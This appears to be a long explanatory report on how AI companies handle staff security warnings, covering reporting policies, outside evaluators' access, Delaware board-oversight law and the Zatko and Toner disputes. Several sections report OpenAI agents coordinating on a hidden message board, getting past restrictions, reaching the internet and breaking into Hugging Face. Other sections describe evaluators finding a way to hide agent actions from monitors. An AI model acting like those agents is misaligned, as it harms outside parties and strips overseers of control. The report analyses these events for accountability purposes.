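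There is a reasonable case for the lighter procedure, because many safety disputes are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and a formal investigation to find a culprit would suit them badly. But the procedure is a poor fit for a complaint like Aschenbrenner's, that OpenAI's leaders would not pay for basic security. The right decision-makers had the information and had decided, so a reviewer who kept to OpenAI's question could close the case without asking whether the security was good enough.

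OpenAI's examples of misconduct include bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data, so an engineer who breaks a rule about protecting model weights has clearly committed misconduct. If the rule itself is too weak, there may be no violation, and a colleague who notices the weakness would have to report it as an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of such concerns don't include poor protection of weights, but its definition is broad enough to cover it, since someone could use a stolen model to hurt people.

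Anthropic's published policy has a similar gap. Employees can report that the company has fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but an employee who thinks the policy asks too little has no breach to report. For example, Anthropic's 2025 security standard left out insiders with access to the systems that process weights. An employee who thought that omission reckless could not have reported it as a breach.

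OpenAI says it can't use metadata from its reporting hotline to identify the person who made a report, and that it can exchange messages with that person without learning their identity. But anonymity offers less protection when few people could have written the report. If only six people have clearance for a system, a detailed report about it narrows the search to those six. An employee may have to leave out details that would make the warning convincing in order to stay anonymous.

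OpenAI's policy barely addresses contact with directors. Employees may report misconduct "in the manner most comfortable to you", and the policy lists recipients only as examples, so it doesn't rule out reporting to a director. For safety concerns, the only route to the board it describes is through Compliance. AIWI noticed that the policy offers no appeal and no direct way to reach the Safety and Security Committee if an employee disagrees with the outcome. The policy neither explicitly forbids nor clearly allows an employee today to make a disclosure to the board like Aschenbrenner's.

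OpenAI's promise against retaliation is fairly generous about motives and mistakes. An employee needs only a reasonable belief in her claim, and loses protection if she knows it is false or misleading. OpenAI counts dismissing or demoting someone, isolating her, or giving her fewer responsibilities as retaliation. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management", and managers who resent a complaint could describe much of what they do in those terms. The promise also does not suspend OpenAI's confidentiality rules, so an employee could still lose her job over a document she attached to her complaint.

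### What AIWI's rating measures

AIWI has made the most detailed independent assessment of any of these policies, OpenAI's from 2024. It compared the policy's text with the best-practice principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International and with the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It also used data from the Future of Life Institute and had specialists in whistleblower protection review the analysis. It gave OpenAI 13 recommendations and discussed them with the company's leaders.

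In January 2026, AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It credited OpenAI with giving Compliance a central role, separating AI safety concerns from misconduct, and setting deadlines. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before the recommendations arrived, so the score doesn't show how much influence AIWI had.

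AIWI called this assessment preliminary and listed serious gaps. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives, and it found no figures on how the system performs. It also found no binding language that would let employees enforce the promise against retaliation beyond what statutes already require. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not commit to asking for an employee's consent before sharing information that could identify them.

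AIWI assessed only the text of OpenAI's policy, not whether OpenAI meets its deadlines or what happens to people who complain. It also warned against concluding that OpenAI's system is weaker than its competitors', since most of them had published no policy to assess. AIWI rates companies separately on transparency. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy and the second by publishing data on the policy's use and results. By December 2025, no AI company had reached the second level. Anthropic had come closest, by committing to monitoring and to internal and external reviews.

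Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of OpenAI's policy was public relations, because it appeared after a damaging public row. The row probably explains why OpenAI published the policy, but a policy adopted for selfish reasons can still be useful. Employees' attitudes are probably better evidence than OpenAI's motives of whether the channels work, and AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

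AIWI also advises employees to see a lawyer before they use these channels for serious concerns, partly because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure doesn't by itself show how dangerous internal reporting is. AIWI also reports that 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had gone to their employer first, so most retaliation cases would involve such people even if internal reporting added no risk. Employers are also less likely to punish people whose reports they don't know about. Still, 95% is well above 75%, and the advice to see a lawyer first is sensible even if internal reporting adds little risk.

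### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In October 2026, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions).

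This general authorisation lets Anthropic employees tell METR about a risk without getting separate permission for each conversation, as long as they don't share customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that Anthropic considers these categories especially likely to leak.

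Press accounts differ on how the exclusions work. CNA describes the three categories as information METR cannot see, while UA.News describes them as information Anthropic can remove from what METR publishes. The first version would limit what an employee may tell METR, and the second would limit what METR may tell the public. The Journal's account supports the first version, so a careful employee would assume that she can't discuss architecture with METR.

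This exclusion could keep METR from hearing about some of the most important risks. In the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. People would then have less of its *chain of thought*, the written intermediate reasoning, to check for signs of bad behaviour. An Anthropic employee worried about this could presumably tell METR that a model had become harder to monitor, but to explain why, she might have to describe its architecture. Anthropic's rule doesn't define the line between describing a model's behaviour and describing its architecture, so she would have to judge that herself or ask.

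Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. CNA reports that Anthropic had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers published, but became more open as the negotiations went on.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrowly defined reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both organisations are official evaluators, but an employee who spoke to SecureBio as freely as she may speak to METR could easily go beyond what Anthropic has authorised.

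### OpenAI's pilot and its later agreements

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system it uses to monitor its AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany them on site, and they used company devices that stayed there. The test was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

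The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. METR said OpenAI did redact some findings. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own, so what OpenAI removed is not public. In a comparable exercise earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems.

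OpenAI had good reason to withhold some details. The researchers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and publishing a working method before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have been reckless. The company said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked. There seems to have been less need to keep the existence of a redaction secret. With a note that OpenAI had removed a passage, readers would know the summary was incomplete, and an attacker would gain almost nothing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

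In a letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and provided data for only one week of the agents' activity. He asked whether OpenAI had refused anything METR and Redwood requested.

Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In October, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders, one of them, Tomek Korbak, called for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to a company list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they can receive depends on their needs and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

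Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and its researchers may speak with employees OpenAI has approved. The rules for those discussions are much tighter than Anthropic's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the researchers, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation turns to anything substantive. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

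An employee who is not on the approved list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. The anonymous line would protect her identity better. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outside researchers notice what they would otherwise miss. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside a company, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

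What an employee tells Apollo may also never reach the public. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This should keep rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that only an insider could know. Apollo may, however, tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

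Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce, for example, can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved. The assessors' different jobs may justify different access, but employees now have to know which assessor they are dealing with. thezvi considers all four assessors good choices, but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee with a warning about broken promises would want an evaluator to check this.

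### The engineer's memo under these rules

The engineer with the memo about the backup server would get different answers at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, she could send the full memo to Compliance, since the company shares reports only with people who need to know. If an OpenAI rule requires a second person to approve downloads of model weights, she has probably found misconduct, and an investigator should look into it. If there is no such rule, Compliance will ask whether the right people have considered the risk.

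OpenAI's assessors would be of little use to her. Apollo is studying whether models work against their developers, so the risk of a person stealing from a server is outside its task. Unless OpenAI had approved her for the project, Apollo would also have to involve OpenAI before discussing the memo. The published terms don't make clear whether sending it to Apollo uninvited would count as a leak. Apollo may receive some of OpenAI's secrets, but OpenAI has not authorised her to choose which ones, so she would be wise to ask first.

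An Anthropic employee who found a security problem could report it anonymously if it breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. She could also take it to METR's staff, because the security of model weights is not an excluded subject. It is less clear how much she should tell them. Anthropic wants her to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks, and under need-to-know rules she might not give such a colleague the name of an unprotected server. She could safely give METR the same outline she would give a board director, and let the security team decide whether METR needs the name.

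## What did OpenAI's executives do with the security warnings of 2026?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this exchange in the New York Times on 29 September 2026, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*.

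The two employees had used an approved route, and the Times does not report that anyone punished them for it.

### What the Times saw and what employees told it

The full article, which DT Next reprinted, relies partly on internal messages and partly on employees it does not name.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests | Messages the Times viewed |
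| Executives answered that the tests had to meet release dates | Unclear: the article does not state whether the Times saw the replies |
| No extra security measures followed | The employees' word |
| Staff asked about weaknesses in software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | Messages the Times viewed |
| OpenAI brushed such questions aside or acted too slowly | The word of two employees |
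| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions | Employees' word |

The employees also said that Sam Altman is not closely involved in security. The Times does not name the executives who answered the emails, so they may not have included Brockman or Stuckey.

The employees got an answer, so the headline's "ignored" is not quite right. Executives apparently understood the concern and decided the schedule mattered more. A review under OpenAI's reporting policy might not have helped much, because the right people may well have made this decision with enough information.

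OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said OpenAI keeps improving its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster". In the remarks the Times printed, he did not deny that the employees had sent the emails or dispute the answer about release dates. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to treat the newspaper's wording with care but a weaker reason to doubt that the messages exist.

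In a November 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the company said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its *sandboxes*, the closed-off environments where it tests new models. Researchers often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure.

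OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The word "now" does not indicate when the reviews began.

Reuters also provides some independent support for Aschenbrenner's account of 2023. Three people said his memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which may help explain why HR objected to how he wrote about China as well as to whom he sent the memo.

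OpenAI does sometimes put safety ahead of speed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The two employees, by contrast, were asking OpenAI to spend time looking for misbehaviour that nobody had yet seen, which is harder to justify to an executive who has a launch date to meet.

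### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. According to the report, several signs of trouble came before the break-in. The agents had turned an internal software service into a message board for leaving each other notes.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left the first note on the message board | The report describes none |
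| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
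| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and the next day found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI was slow even to learn that it was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

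The report also shows how a warning can fail to reach leaders. At least two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, the internal team in May and the responders on 27 June. Yet OpenAI states that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders had evidence of a serious compromise, but they seem to have treated it as a fault in one service and missed that agents had been working together to get around their restrictions.

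OpenAI does not say which team noticed the internet access in May or whether that team told anyone. The team may have kept the observation to itself, or a manager may have failed to pass it on. Metz and Stone write in Bloomberg that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. Some employees did know, but that doesn't show that executives did.

The alert of 27 June reached on-call staff who could act on it. They connected it to the test and the message board, and decided to let the test run. OpenAI acted more forcefully after the outage eight days later, but within two days it had fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision of 27 June, and nothing published suggests that the on-call staff were worried about a release date. They may have thought the test was still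 under control.

So the three failures need different remedies:

- **A warning that did not arrive.** The leaders handling the July incident did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June. Clearer rules about whom to tell could have helped.
- **A warning that lost to a deadline.** Executives received the two employees' emails and, on the Times's account, put the release schedule first. Better reporting channels would not have changed this, because the emails had already reached the top.
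- **A warning acted on too late.** Responders investigated on 27 June, but OpenAI did not take the service offline until 5 July. A rule that required staff to stop a test when in doubt could have helped.

OpenAI admits some of this. It writes in the technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, has "should have" in the same sentence. That is a considerably larger admission, because it concedes a mistake and not only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI also accepts in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quoted the milder sentence from the report, as did Metz and Stone.

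The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry therefore could not establish who had known what in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the two employees' emails, and the Times does not connect the emails to any of these signals.

### How OpenAI treated bug reports from outsiders

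Security researchers outside OpenAI also said the company was reluctant to listen. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic AI model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository that holds much of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says the repository contains neither model weights nor the critical details of its models.

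OpenAI at first objected to Hacktron's methods. In messages the Times saw, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. A researcher can often prove that a vulnerability exists without going far into a company's systems, and a company has to investigate any intrusion into employees' accounts as if it were hostile. But the depth of the intrusion also made the finding hard to dismiss.

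In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst there, said the report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme and reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. He said they were all responsive, and OpenAI fixed the bug. It paid the group $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw.

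Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws reported by outside researchers. That fits poorly with Wardle's experience of the official channel, although the company may have acted quickly once the right people knew. Most people who find a flaw don't have friends at OpenAI. The evidence here is only two cases, both from researchers willing to talk to a newspaper. Researchers with routine reports had little reason to contact one.

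### Does hindsight make the warnings look stronger?

After an accident, almost any earlier complaint about safety can look like a prediction of it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its executives received in 2026, how many they acted on, or how many they rejected without any harm. The employees spoke to the Times after the attack, when it was easier to see which of their concerns had mattered.

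The emails may not have been about the tests that went wrong. Executives cited release dates, but the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since released, played a smaller part. The Times does not identify the models that worried the employees, and it describes a general concern about monitoring rather than a forecast that agents would attack another company.

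The alert of 27 June was also more ambiguous at the time than it looks now. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so responders would have expected some hacking. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and staff had no earlier case to compare the alert with.

But executives didn't have to foresee the break-in at Hugging Face to see why it made sense to monitor models that were trying to hack things. Employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later found a gap there. The company already used automated systems to read models' chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack.

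OpenAI says that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports the employees, but less than it seems to, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. The monitors it had in the spring might have missed more. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents.

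The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found evidence that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal service, and colleagues had already traced suspicious activity on that service to agents under test. OpenAI then had enough information to ask whether its agents could break out again, although different people held different parts of it.

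### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new monitoring and a two-week pause in some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system should alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test.

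For the most serious alerts, this rule reverses the presumption that staff seem to have followed on 27 June, when the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Responders now need a reason to let a test continue. In its technical report, OpenAI words the rule a little more softly, saying that the teams are "expected" to pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

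By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. Reuters reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of securing the company's internal systems, and one person said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

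The company also changed how it deals with outsiders. In September it acknowledged that it had not told the public about an incident in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour only after researchers published their own findings. In November it more than quadrupled its rewards for critical security flaws, offering up to $172,000 for exceptional ones, according to a company post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI announced its next round of security work after Reuters asked for comment on the employees' complaints. It may have planned the work earlier, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the work to the complaints alone.

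In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models.

These changes would help the employees who saw the message board more than the two who wrote the emails. An alert about a misbehaving model now triggers a deadline, but an email arguing that OpenAI monitors too few of its tests does not, and an executive could still respond to one by citing a release date.

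On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had been through a public break-in, official investigations and a second failure of its safeguards. Its executives may have become more willing to listen to warnings, or the harm from ignoring one may have become too obvious.

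## What changes when a security warning reaches the board?

Once a security warning reaches the board, its directors can no longer say they weren't told. They can question the executives, delay a release or replace the chief executive. If they do little, courts in Delaware, whose law governs OpenAI's boards and those of many other large US companies, will rarely make them pay damages.

Directors depend on the people they supervise for information. Most directors have other jobs, and executives prepare most of what they read about the company. Managers tend to dislike board disclosures because an employee who writes to a director bypasses those executives, and directors may need the disclosures for the same reason.

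### Should warnings reach directors only through management?

Executives can make a decent case for sending security warnings to the board through a single channel. An engineer who finds an unprotected server may not know that another team will switch it off next week. A director who reads one alarming memo can't tell whether it describes the company's worst weakness or a minor one. Opening the memo outside the company's systems may also expose secrets. If everyone with a worry wrote to the board, directors would end up doing the security team's job badly.

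This argument fails when the complaint is about management. An executive who has put a release date ahead of better monitoring has little reason to tell the board that staff disagree, and if he does, he will write the summary himself. Directors can't easily notice the omission, because the report they get looks much like one from a company with no bad news.

An employee can deal with the worry about secrecy by leaving out the technical details. The worry about accuracy is harder to deal with, because a responsible director will ask the executives for their side before acting, and the executives may well guess who complained.

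### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to be informed and attentive, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly for the company's benefit. Delaware lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such clauses are very common.

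In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, wrote that directors are liable for failed oversight only if they lacked good faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed this and placed such failures under the duty of loyalty. Directors who knowingly make no effort to supervise the company act in bad faith, so a charter clause limiting their liability does not protect them.

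In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule to a cyberattack. The shareholders who sued alleged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, the main product of the software company SolarWinds. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value. The shareholders sought damages from the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity.

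To succeed with a claim like this, shareholders have to do the following:

1. Show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or that they had a system and consciously ignored it. Ignoring "red flags", warnings so clear that inaction implies bad faith, can establish the latter.
2. Show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough.
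3. Connect the directors' failure to the harm the company suffered.

Most claims that courts have allowed to proceed concern companies that broke the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, directors had no board-level system for monitoring their company's compliance with food safety rules before a listeria outbreak. Boeing's directors failed to monitor compliance with aircraft safety rules even after two fatal crashes.

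SolarWinds, by contrast, was the victim of a crime, and the shareholders could not point to a law that specified how it had to protect itself. The judge, Vice Chancellor Glasscock, called cybersecurity "mission critical" for companies of this kind. But he found no sign of bad faith, so he did not decide whether the duty of oversight covers such business risks.

Two board committees at SolarWinds shared responsibility for cybersecurity. Executives briefed one in February 2019, but the further discussion it planned never took place. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity. Glasscock thought this looked "far from ideal" in hindsight but was not an "utter failure" to set up a reporting system, since both committees were genuine and one had discussed the risk.

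The shareholders also pointed to several warnings:

| Warning | Who received it | Why it did not count against the directors |
|---|---|---|
| A security strategist's presentation on the company's failings in 2017, and his later resignation email | Technology and marketing executives | It predated the listing, and nothing showed that the board knew of it |
| The briefing of February 2019 | A board committee | It described a general danger and did not call for action by the board |
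| An outsider's email of November 2019 about the insecure password "solarwinds123" | The IT team | Nothing showed that the board knew of it |
| General warnings to the industry | Companies at large | They did not concern SolarWinds in particular |

As far as the shareholders could show, the most specific warnings reached only management or the IT team. Glasscock reasoned that directors who had not heard of the password could not have acted in bad faith about it. If the strategist had sent his presentation to the directors after the listing, the shareholders would have had evidence of what the board knew.

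A written warning weakens the directors' other defences much less. Suppose a director at a company like SolarWinds receives the engineer's memo about the backup server. She takes it to the risk committee, asks the head of security for a reply and accepts a plan to fix the server within six months. Even if thieves get in after three months, she will almost certainly not be held liable, because a court will treat the choice of timetable as a business judgement.

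If a director understands that the danger is grave and only files the memo, shareholders have some basis for a case against her. They would normally have to show that at least half the board faced a similar risk of liability, because otherwise the board decides whether the company should sue. A memo to one director proves little about what the others knew. An employee who wants the whole board to feel responsible would do better to write to a committee and ask that its minutes record the discussion.

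Those minutes can also help the directors. At SolarWinds, the minutes recorded that a "discussion ensued" after the 2019 briefing, which supported the view that the committee had done its job. The law gives directors a reason to document a response to a warning, though not necessarily to fix the problem. It also gives them a slight reason to prefer not to hear about the problem. The requirement to have a reporting system is supposed to prevent deliberate ignorance, but SolarWinds' directors met it by having two committees, even though they received very little information.

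### Peiter Zatko's dispute with Twitter

Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security, and his job included reporting directly to the board. He says management interfered with what he told the directors.

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, recruited Zatko in 2020 after hackers used the accounts of world leaders to run a Bitcoin scam. Dorsey left in November 2021 and Parag Agrawal succeeded him. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Agrawal dismissed Zatko on 19 January 2022, about 14 months after he joined.

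In July 2022, Zatko sent Congress and several regulators a disclosure of about 200 pages. Its central claim was that Twitter had deceived regulators, investors and its own directors about serious security weaknesses (Schweller, 2022, *Former Twitter Security Chief Files Whistleblower Disclosure Alleging “Egregious Deficiencies”*).

According to a CNN summary quoted in the trade magazine Security Management, Zatko said that executives told him to give directors his initial findings orally instead of in a detailed written account. He also said they ordered him to present selected and misleading data, so that Twitter would seem to be making progress on urgent problems, and had a consulting firm's report scrubbed without his knowledge. ABC 17 News' *How a 51-year-old celebrity hacker upended one of the world's most influential* also reports his claim that Agrawal misled the board by discouraging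 him from describing the weaknesses in full.

The instruction to report orally matters because a spoken briefing leaves much less proof of what directors knew, and the SolarWinds case depended largely on such proof.

Twitter told CNN (2022) that it had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". It called his account a "false narrative" that was full of inconsistencies and lacked important context, and complained of his "opportunistic timing". Twitter was suing Elon Musk at the time to make him complete his purchase of the company, so damaging claims about its security could have cost it a lot of money.

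Zatko said that Twitter dismissed him after he raised his concerns with management, including Agrawal (Nicodemus, 2022). The sequence gives his account some support, but not much. New chief executives often replace senior staff, and a head of security who constantly raises problems will disagree with management whether or not he is good at the job. Twitter's chief information security officer left the same week, which fits either a purge of critics or an ordinary change of team. The allegation about the consultants would be easier to check than the one about his performance, because an investigator could compare the consultants' original report with the version the board received.

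The dispute ended without a public test of that kind. The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2022, before Zatko went to the authorities, Twitter had agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. The payment is poor evidence about the board, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones. Zatko testified to the Senate in September. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter the next month, dismissed Agrawal and dissolved the board.

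Aschenbrenner says his trouble began because he gave his memo to directors. Zatko's case suggests that permission to address the board is much less useful if the chief executive can edit the presentation. If Zatko is right, the Delaware rule oddly gave Twitter's directors a better defence against a lawsuit because executives had kept them uninformed.

### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

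Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023. On a podcast the following May, she said Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes "outright lying". Her best-known example was that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024).

Her claim that Altman often gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes matters more for security warnings. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. If she is right, the board had a reporting system but could not rely on the reports.

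Toner also described how hard it was even for senior people to go to the board. In ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, she says that two executives told directors about experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she added that some executives had since tried to minimise what they had said. Directors who act on private conversations risk having their sources deny or soften the complaint once the chief executive is back in charge.

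Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. In Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, he cites an independent review, which concluded that the earlier board had not removed Altman out of concern about product safety or security. That finding is about the board's motives and doesn't contradict Toner's claim that Altman misinformed the directors about safety processes, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that his products are dangerous.

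Toner's account gained some support in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure went to trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

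Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This resembles what Toner describes, though Altman made the statement to an executive, not the board. Murati had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed directors to justify his removal, so it is harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

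Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when asked about his honesty, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. The jury rejected Musk's suit, but it was not deciding whether Altman had misled his directors.

### The reported staff letter of 2023

OpenAI employees may have sent the board a written warning shortly before it removed Altman. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) summarises a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, who said several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which had produced an AI system that could solve grade-school mathematics problems.

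One of the two sources said that after Reuters contacted Murati, she acknowledged both the project and a letter in an internal message. Hetzner describes the letter as sent "by the board", presumably a slip for "to the board". OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. The Verge then quoted an unnamed person who said the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

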